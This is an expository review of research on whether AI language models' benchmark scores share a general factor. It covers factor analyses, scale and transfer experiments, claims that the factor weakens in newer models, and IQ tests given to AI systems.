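Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested structure most thoroughly. They analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six benchmarks. This let them compare six structures. Treating each benchmark as a separate, unrelated ability gave the worst fit (an RMSEA of 0.09, where lower is better), and a single general factor gave 0.06. A bifactor model, which adds one factor per benchmark to the general factor, reached 0.05 and also predicted held-out answers well. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model overall, although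 a higher-order model did almost as well on both fit and prediction.

This result, from different benchmarks and many more models, supports the kind of structure that Ilić and Gignac chose after seeing their results. But when Hardy and colleagues shuffled questions at random between benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Questions from different benchmarks evidently share features.

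Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in benchmark scores. Who had uploaded a model accounted for about 9%, more than its architecture (4%) or its type of tuning (2%). An uploader's effect is noise to someone comparing architectures, but it may reflect real skill in training. The additional factors did not all change in the same direction. Using a chat format was associated with much better instruction following than the general factor predicted, and with worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

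### Near-copies

Hardy and colleagues call the presence of many related models in one sample "pseudo-replication". At its simplest, it makes results look more precise than they are. If every model appeared ten times, the correlations would stay the same, but the sample would look ten times as large. Uneven copying can also change the correlations. If a leaderboard contained 500 copies of one strong model and 500 of a weak model that was worse at everything, every pair of tests would correlate at nearly 1, even though the data compared only two systems.

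*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists a family of 143 models that all descend from a single checkpoint, or saved version, of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-7B. Results can still differ within a family. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), results for merged and fine-tuned models of the same family had a median correlation of 0.68 on the questions of MMLU.

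Models from different families also resemble one another. Among 17 models that handle both images and text, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and calculates that the 17 together carry less information than three independent models would. Shared family membership accounts for little of this overlap, since 17 models with a correlation of 0.55 between every pair would give nearly the same result.

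Ilić and Gignac filtered out copies by comparing names, which is a crude method. It misses any copy with an unrelated name. Taken literally, the rule also treats any two models of equal size as duplicates if their names have 20 characters or fewer, however different the models are. The agreement between the three samples is better evidence that copying did not create the result. Hardy and colleagues also provide better evidence, because they estimated the effect of each group of uploaders and still found a strong general factor. Neither check shows how many models in the data are truly independent, so the margins of error in these studies are probably too narrow.

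### Labels, missing scores and absent models

Researchers decide by judgement which ability a test measures, and they disagree. Ilić and Gignac counted HellaSwag as fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge, and in their analysis it loaded at 0.88 on comprehension and −0.04 on reasoning. The correlations among the 591 models also count against the fluid reasoning label. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, but at 0.83 to 0.86 with the three knowledge tests. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions that Ilić and Gignac had taken from the same elementary mathematics test and assigned to different abilities. Ilić and Gignac concede that they had no good measure of fluid reasoning, so the absence of a fluid reasoning factor from their results is weak evidence about how models reason.

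Missing scores limit the choice of both tests and models. Burnell and colleagues discarded several tasks with scores for too few models, and left out models missing three or more scores. Haznitrama and colleagues used only benchmarks with results for over 100 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which tracks the general factor over time, has complete scores on five benchmarks for just 19 models. Researchers are likely to leave out benchmarks that are new, expensive or awkward to run, and those may be the ones on which models differ in unusual ways.

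The largest samples also contain few of the strongest systems, because the leading commercial developers do not release their models' parameters for download. Half the models in the 2024 sample had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and only ten had more than 80 billion. A sample that ranges from very weak to fairly strong models tends to show higher correlations than one limited to the best. Kearns doubts whether language models form a statistical population at all. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change so quickly that a factor found one year may not reappear the next.

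### Where the studies agree

| Study | Models | Tests | Structure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor (66%) and one for knowledge and reading |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor (75%) |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | General factor and one for each benchmark |

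All five teams found that a few dimensions summarize most of the differences between models. The studies that list many factors used the widest range of tasks, and they either let the factors correlate or ruled out a general factor in advance. None of them gives good reason to think that language models' abilities are independent. The positive manifold is about as well established for these populations of models as public leaderboard data allow, and it is stronger than in people.

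The 591-model study and *AI Cartography*, the two analyses that tested a general factor against more detailed structures, also found that it is not enough by itself. The information it omits matters most when choosing between the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after allowing for noise, the new ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

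## Why test scores rise together: Epoch AI's benchmark data and the rival explanations

The factor analyses of open models did not settle why scores on such different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has examined the question using scores that include the leading commercial systems. It collects these scores for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3, reports a component analysis of the scores and gives two interpretations of the result.

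### One large component and a faint second one

The author kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so the author filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five nearest neighbours. This method is reasonable, but it may make models look more alike than they are. If a model is unusually strong on a test it never took, the filled-in score won't show it.

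The first principal component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even (the twelve largest ranged from 0.19 to 0.30), so it is close to a plain average of the benchmarks. Its share of the variance is lower than the 66 to 80% found in several samples of open models, probably because this analysis covered more benchmarks and a narrower range of models, both of which lower the percentage.

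By parallel analysis, the second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests that require the model to act: doing office work in a simulated company, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*. Its largest negative weights were on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The author first described the pattern as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics, but a colleague who saw it said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

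Some of this contrast is built into the method. The second component must be at right angles to the first, and the first has only positive weights, so the second must have weights of both signs. A model that scores high on the second component is therefore worse at vision and mathematics than its overall level would suggest, but it may still be good at both.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Most of what the benchmarks have in common evidently comes from something other than subject matter. The individual correlations are uncertain, since some pairs of benchmarks may have shared only five models. With five models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12%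 of the time.

Epoch AI also warns that wide time spans inflate these figures. Results for Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is less predictable.

### Deep and contingent

The Claudiness post offers two readings of the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

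The author finds precedents for both readings. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. The author moved slightly towards the contingent reading because of the Claudiness component. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also fits the contingent reading, although they might spend the money even if skills did transfer.

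"Deep" and "contingent" are the two ends of a range. Several more specific explanations fall between them or apply alongside them:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Scale: larger training runs improve everything | Correlations largely vanish among models of equal scale |
| Overlapping demands: different tests need some of the same steps | Tests with more steps in common correlate more strongly |
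| Mutualism: abilities help one another grow | Training one ability raises others, and correlations strengthen during training |
| Practice: some models have trained more on test-like tasks | Correlations fall when every model gets equal practice |
| Developers work on everything at once | Skills that no developer works on fall behind |
| Wide time spans: newer models are better at most things | Correlations fall once the time trend is removed |

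### Scale

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made the best-known case for scale. They studied 77 base models, which have had no extra training in following instructions, from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. Within each family, a model's standing S on the first component followed the formula

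S ≈ θ × log C + ν

Here C is the computing power used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The constants θ and ν differ from family to family. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount to S. Log C accounted for more than 90% of the variation within a family.

Under this account, a general factor can appear even if abilities have nothing in common except that more computing power improves each of them. But the formula has separate constants for each model family, so computing power alone does not determine a model's capability. The researchers also found that the second and third components, which emphasised reasoning and programming, generally followed the same kind of formula.

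Kearns tested how much the scores on different tasks still correlate after removing the effect of model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by the number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48, about the same as the average correlation between human ability tests.

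Parameter count also cannot fully explain the correlations between tasks. It explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in the task scores. If model size were the only reason scores on two tasks were correlated, their correlation would equal the product of each task's correlation with size. Even for two tasks at the top of that range, this is √0.52 × √0.52, or 0.52, which is below the observed average. However, parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it ignores the amount and quality of the training text. Controlling for those differences too would probably lower the correlations further.

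Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several abilities and those abilities affect the scores, with an allowance for error in each task. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor had accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%, and Kearns concluded that the general factor was a proxy for size.

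The results do not support that conclusion, because the structured model also assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. A version that kept the S-shape but left out size divided the variance in almost the same way, 41% and 37%, so the S-shape, rather than size, broke up the large factor. The factors could also correlate with one another, which leaves room for a general factor above them.

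The gain in prediction is uncertain too. Kearns withheld each task in turn, fitted the models to the lowest 80% of scores on it and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared errors were:

| Basis for prediction | Error on unseen scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model's error was 22% lower than that of the principal components, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The withheld tasks came from the same collection as the others and used the same multiple-choice format, so they were not new benchmarks in the usual sense. The poor result for parameter count is more informative, because it shows that scores on other tasks predict a model's performance much better than its size does.

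### Overlapping demands

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear where no general ability exists. He generated test scores from dice throws, and they correlated in the way Spearman had taken as evidence of one common function.

In the simplest version of his theory, the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 100 elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and a test score is the sum of the 50 elements that the test uses. Two tests will have about 25 elements in common. The covariance of their scores is then 25 and the variance of each is 50, so their correlation is

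25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

Six such tests, each pair correlated at 0.5, give a first eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the first component explains 3.5/6, or 58%, of the variance, even though the setup includes no general ability. A person's score on this component mostly reflects how many good elements that person has.

More generally, if each test uses a share p of the elements, two tests have a share p² in common, and their correlation is p²/p = p. To produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found in language models, each test would have to use 73% of the elements. That is plausible for written benchmarks, since they all require a model to read a question, follow instructions and produce an answer in the right form.

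Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is more specific about the elements. It holds that most tests draw on a limited set of general processes, such as working memory and control of attention, while other processes serve only one kind of test. The general processes also act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will fail it, however good their spatial or verbal skills. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests a possible equivalent in AI systems, the length of text over which a system can keep reasoning coherently.

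Kearns's data fit the idea that scores rise together because tasks draw on some of the same skills. Scores on two tasks that both involve looking up properties in a list correlated at 0.93, while scores on judging whether a statement about sport is plausible and on working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. But these figures do not rule out a single ability, because a task that depends on it only weakly would also have low correlations with the rest.

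### Mutualism

The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson, for example, and someone who reasons well can guess the meanings of more new words.

A model with two abilities shows how this works. Let a and b be the levels that the abilities would reach on their own, and let m be the help that each gives the other. The final levels A and B are

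A = a + mB and B = b + mA

Solving these gives A = (a + mb)/(1 − m²), and the same for B with a and b swapped. Each final level therefore depends on both starting values. If a and b are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the correlation between A and B is 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.27, the correlation is about 0.5.

Under mutualism, two AI systems with the same training budget could end up with very different scores on every test because of small early advantages. To distinguish mutualism from Thomson's theory, researchers would have to follow many models through training and see whether the correlations between test scores grow. Both theories predict that training one skill should often improve others, which researchers can test directly.

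### Equal practice

A model may also score well because its developer added exam-style questions to the training text. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, because the exam itself has not leaked. The model will still do better on the exam than an equally good model without the preparation. If some developers prepare their models for every popular benchmark and others for none, that difference alone will make scores correlate across benchmarks.

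Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this difference by giving every model the same practice. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on that benchmark's practice questions before testing them, which produced 1,464 separately trained versions.

Agreement between rankings rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, whereas the correlations should have fallen if unequal practice had created them. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. At least in this population, uneven practice had made the common factor look weaker than it was.

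That factor looks a lot like scale. Scores on it rose with the computing power used in training, and the models ranged from 70 million parameters to 200 times that size. How well base models predicted the next word before the extra practice was already a good guide to their ranking afterwards. The experiment therefore counts against practice as the main cause, but it does not separate scale from a single underlying ability. It also does not rule out that all the models learned the same broad mix of skills from similar web text.

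### Does training one skill lift others?

The clearest prediction of the contingent reading is that, if abilities are separate, a model trained only on logic puzzles should get no better at mathematics.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 problems from one field at a time. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The gains in percentage points were:

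| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **25.7** | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | **27.3** | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | **76.6** | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | **26.7** |

Mathematics improved by a similar amount whatever the model practised, while logic and puzzles each improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. Training on logic raised mathematics by 24 points, but training on mathematics raised logic by only 9. A single ability would not easily produce this asymmetry. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text already contained a lot of mathematics, and that any reinforcement learning therefore brought out the skill.

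The gains in the science column should be discounted further. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored around 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, it still scored below 25%, so these gains may have little to do with science.

Other experiments suggest that format explains only part of the gains. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics, web or chat prompts raised scores on a programming test by 24 to 26 points, although the mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming. On a mathematics test, the proportion of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while format errors had been rare from the start. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples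 to mathematical statements improved from 83% to 88% on school word problems, where it already formatted its answers correctly. This gain is much smaller than the mathematics gains in the table, and the training and test were both mathematical.

The method of training matters as much as the subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement, and another by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model. These are average scores on four tests of each kind:

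| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Other reasoning | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Conversation, instructions and facts | 46 | 21 | 53 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but one improved at ordinary conversation and following instructions while the other lost more than half its score there. Most of the reinforcement-trained copy's gain in other reasoning came from a planning test, where its score rose from 11% to 65%. Its scores on the other three tests rose by about 10 points on average. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60 for this copy's other reasoning after training, but the four scores they list average 51.

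Training a model in one skill can also weaken another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. When they reversed the order, the science score ended at 41%. The simple form of mutualism, in which abilities only help each other, does not allow for such losses.

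In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games learned little about the games but improved by 21.8% on algebra. Skill at games probably didn't carry over, since the models had barely acquired any. Reinforcement learning may instead have encouraged a general habit, such as working through a problem before answering, which would be an overlapping demand in Thomson's sense.

Transfer is weakest where answers are hard to check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training runs with nearly the same accuracy on checkable tasks scored from 64 to 79 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, depending on how the model had been trained.

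The experiments show that training on one skill often improves others, so abilities are not fully separate, but the gains are too uneven for a single ability to explain them all. The results best fit the view that different tasks require overlapping sets of abilities, with scale and developers' efforts to improve many skills at once adding to the correlations. However, the experiments were small and used models far weaker than the best commercial ones, and transfer may improve as models and training runs grow.

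Epoch AI's 2026 article gives some evidence that it does. Leading systems have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch AI keeps secret and which developers are unlikely to have trained on. They are also nearly as good at building large programs in rare programming languages as in common ones. A computer can check the answers to both tasks, and the article leaves open how far such gains extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

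## Whether the general factor weakens as models advance: 39 models from 2019 to 2025

Most factor analyses of AI benchmarks pool models of different ages, which hides any change between generations. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for such a change in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, released in April 2026. He concluded that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, and that it has weakened since, as developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If he is right, a single score for general capability becomes less informative as systems improve.

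### The scores and the four periods

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the table is empty. Older models were never run on the newer benchmarks, and developers seldom report new models' scores on the older ones. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Leaving out GPQA Diamond raises the number to 22.

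Across the 19 models, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance. Some of this reflects the wide span of release dates. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which covers 757 models, reports a correlation of 0.88 between release date and overall capability. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysed how far each model scored above or below the line. The first component accounted for 77% of the variance in these differences. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, so release date alone does not explain the general factor.

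To see whether the factor had changed, he divided the 22 models into periods and analysed each one separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

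The current version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of "increasing specialization, not increasing generality".

### Too few models

The 64% comes from four models. If four models had random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average, because chance correlations are large in such a small sample. With three models, the average would be above 70%. The first and last rows of the table therefore provide almost no evidence of a rise or a fall.

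Krakauer concedes that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the last period, and he calls the apparent second factor in that period descriptive. He reports an eigenvalue of 1.88 for this factor, which is impossible because the first component has 64% of the variance, leaving only 1.44 for the other three components combined. The correct value is about 1.41.

The remaining drop, from 92% to 80%, could be due to chance. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true correlation between 0.53 and 0.98, a range that includes the later average of 0.73. Averaging six correlations reduces the uncertainty only a little, because all six depend on the same eight models.

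The decline almost disappears when the periods are pooled. Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. On four benchmarks, it explained more than 90% of the variance throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. A statistical test found a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004), but he points out that each step differs from the last by only one model. He argues that the older models in the pool mask the recent decline. That may well be true, but the case for a decline then depends on the small samples from the separate periods.

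One of his other measures is in error. The effective dimension of a set of tests is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance. It equals 1 when one component accounts for everything, and 5 when five components have equal shares. Krakauer reports that it rose to 1.9 on the five benchmarks. But his shares are 90%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6%, which give

1 / (0.90² + 0.066² + 0.019² + 0.009² + 0.006²) ≈ 1.2

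Elsewhere in the paper he gives 1.23 for the same data. An effective dimension of 1.9 would require the first component to explain between 61% and 71% of the variance.

### Restriction of range

Even a well-measured fall in correlations need not mean that abilities are drifting apart. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a shared factor, with a variance of 4 across models, and noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between the tests is

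4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Now take a group of models that are closer to one another in strength, so that the factor's variance is only 1. The correlation becomes

1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The abilities have not changed, and one more unit of the factor still adds one point to each score. But the models differ less on the factor, so noise accounts for more of the differences in their scores. Statisticians call this restriction of range. With four such tests, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 85% to 62.5%, which is not far from the fall Krakauer reports.

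His periods differ in range. The second lasted 13 months, although he argues that time trends cannot explain the drop between the second and third periods because each lasted only a few months. The second also included Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. Scores on MATH were rising by about 34 points a year, so the trend alone would spread models over about 37 points in the second period and 17 in the third.

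Removing the time trend also restricts the range, because it takes out the part of the general factor that grew with time. A first component of 90% on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.875. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If it explained 60% in all of them, and progress came entirely through the general factor, the correlation left over would be

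(0.875 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.69

Krakauer found 0.71. The fall from 90% to 77% is therefore about what we would expect if the general factor had not changed. He takes the 77% to describe the current state of the field because he found the same figure for mid-2024 on the five benchmarks. But the figure comes from all 19 models, old and new.

### Tests near their ceiling

A test that has become too easy weakens correlations in much the same way. Suppose each model has the same true success rate on two tests of 150 questions each. If those rates average 60% across models with a standard deviation of 15 points, the chance error in a score is about 4 points and the tests correlate at 15²/(15² + 4²), or 0.93. If the rates average 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance error is about 1.8 points and the correlation drops to 0.55.

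Krakauer estimates that MMLU scores level off at 94%, and he warns that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis. *The Price of Intelligence* identifies three benchmarks as saturated, with leading models within 5 points of the maximum. Programming tests have the same problem. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the five best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, were 1.3 points apart. That is less than the chance error in a score near 80% on that test, which is about 1.8 points. The same five models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

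### Two clusters beneath the factor

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of the 19 models. In the residual scores, MATH and GPQA still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). He calls the first pair a reasoning cluster and the second an execution cluster. Seven of the ten correlations between the residual scores were negative, the strongest being −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA. Krakauer infers that models gain in reasoning partly at the expense of routine execution.

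As with the Claudiness component, the method produces most of those negative correlations. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so after it is removed, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. If the remainders have equal variance, their correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

Which tests pair up is more informative, because the method does not determine it. The same pairs stand out after the time trend is removed. GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90 and MATH and GPQA at 0.86, compared with 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA. But the clusters may reflect difficulty as much as kinds of thinking, since GSM8K, the easier mathematics test, falls in with short programming tasks, and MATH, the harder one, with graduate science. The reasoning cluster was also unstable. With the time trend removed, its correlation fell from 0.92 in the second period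 to 0.13 in the third, with seven models in each.

Krakauer emphasizes a "rotation" in the general factor when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 entered the data, and connects it with models using tools such as code interpreters for routine work. The rotation was small. The weights turned by 6.4 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.99 between the old and new weights (1 would mean identical). These benchmarks were also designed for models without tools, which counts against Krakauer's explanation.

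### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people for almost a century. In 1927 Spearman proposed that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people, which is now known as his law of diminishing returns. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) traces the idea to his finding that test scores correlated less strongly among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. One possible reason is that weak basic processes hold low scorers back on every test, while high scorers differ mainly in particular skills.

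The effect is modest where it appears. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes 10,535 Irish schoolchildren grouped by their verbal reasoning scores. The first component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found differences in the same direction among British twins aged 7, 9 and 10, but most were not statistically significant.

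Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, gathered 408 studies from a hundred years of research. Bardach and colleagues consider the support for the law relatively consistent. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) are more doubtful. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, they say that the tendency holds on average, but that only a little more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis confirm it directly.

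They also showed how easily selection can produce the pattern the law predicts. They generated 17,000 artificial test-takers whose scores did not follow the law, then removed the strongest 28%. Correlations between tests of different abilities fell from about 0.57 to 0.33. Changing the mix of easy and hard questions also distorted the results, and they could not clearly distinguish either case from a real effect with their statistical method.

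Many human studies split one sample at the median, which narrows the range of ability in both halves by a similar amount. A fair test for AI would likewise need to compare groups of older and newer models that have the same spread of ability, on benchmarks hard enough for both.

### Larger samples and newer models

Studies that compare models by size do not show a clear trend either. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) covers more than 80 models and 37 benchmarks, and reports that groups of related abilities appear or disappear as models get larger. Its results above 20 billion parameters were unstable because there were so few models of that size. The analysis by Maimon and colleagues assumed from the start that skills were separate. For seven of its eight skills, suitable training mattered more than size, and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters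 got the top scores.

*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a large Chinese-language evaluation, makes the strongest claim of specialisation. It tested 304 models on 22 dimensions and reports an average correlation of only 0.26. It also ranked the models under three sets of weights, which favoured general, professional or reasoning tasks. The models' largest changes in rank averaged 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older Chinese benchmarks. The paper concludes that modern models are "highly specialized rather than generally superior". These results are from a single snapshot, so they cannot show that models have become more specialised over time.

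Their own summary scores also suggest a correlation higher than 0.26. Among the 189 commercial models, scores in the seven main subject areas have standard deviations of 8 to 11 points, and the overall score, which is their average, has a standard deviation of 7.6. If the areas correlated at 0.26, strengths in some would partly offset weaknesses in others, and the overall standard deviation would be about 5.6. For it to be 7.6, the average correlation must be about 0.6. Broad areas should correlate more than the narrower dimensions within them, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Also, a shift of 11.4 places is less than 4% of a list of 304.

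The general factor still appears strong among leading systems. Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond across 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026, though developers reported most of the scores themselves. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used more consistent data from one independent tester, which had run 96 systems on the same 12 benchmarks by July 2026. Some of these systems were the same model at different reasoning settings. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed to distinguish it from random data.

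Zhu removed the release-date trend too. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the drop's 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Since a sample of 96 systems is too small to measure a change of that size precisely, samples of seven or eight are too small as well.

Zhu did find some structure beyond the general factor. He predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on seven of the eight remaining benchmarks. The plain average did better with methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

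## Human IQ tests given to AI systems

An IQ score compares the test-taker with people, unlike factor analyses, which compare AI systems with one another. Since 2024, news reports have regularly announced the IQ of the latest model.

### What an IQ score is

An IQ score expresses a rank. The test's publisher first gives the test to a norm sample, a group of people chosen to resemble the population. If the sample averages M right answers with a standard deviation of SD, someone with X right answers gets

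IQ = 100 + 15 × (X − M)/SD

Suppose the average score is 18 right answers and the standard deviation is 5. Someone with 28 right answers is two standard deviations above average and has an IQ of 130, which puts them in about the top 2%.

Very high IQ scores are based on little data. In a norm sample of 2,000, about 46 people would score above 130 but only two or three above 145. The website *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* nevertheless gives the leading models of 2025 scores of 195 or more, a level that about one living person would be expected to reach, though it lists norming among its reasons for caution.

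We can rank an AI system's number of correct answers on an IQ test against people's. But as with the ANALOGY program, this ranking describes only the system's performance on that test, unless someone shows separately that the score predicts other abilities in AI systems too.

### The Mensa puzzles on TrackingAI

The best-known scores come from TrackingAI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. Its public test is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which has a 25-minute limit and 35 visual puzzles with six possible answers each. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, offers it online for practice and uses a separate, authorised test for admission.

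Lott tests more than 30 models every week and averages each one's last seven results. By late September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had answered all 35 questions correctly seven times in a row, according to the NetEase (网易) article *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026). TrackingAI scores this as an IQ of 151, although Mensa's scale for people stops at 145.

The IQ scores in the article fit a formula of 46 points plus 3 for each right answer, so 35 right answers give 151 and 34 give 148. A program that picked answers at random would get about six right, for an IQ of 64, and some models scored exactly that in early 2024. A person with an IQ of 64 can usually hold a conversation and learn everyday skills, but getting that score by random guessing doesn't show either ability.

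### Items in the training data

The Mensa puzzles are public, so a model may have been trained on them and their answers. TrackingAI therefore also uses an offline test. According to TrackingAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site does not publish the test's questions, answers or images.

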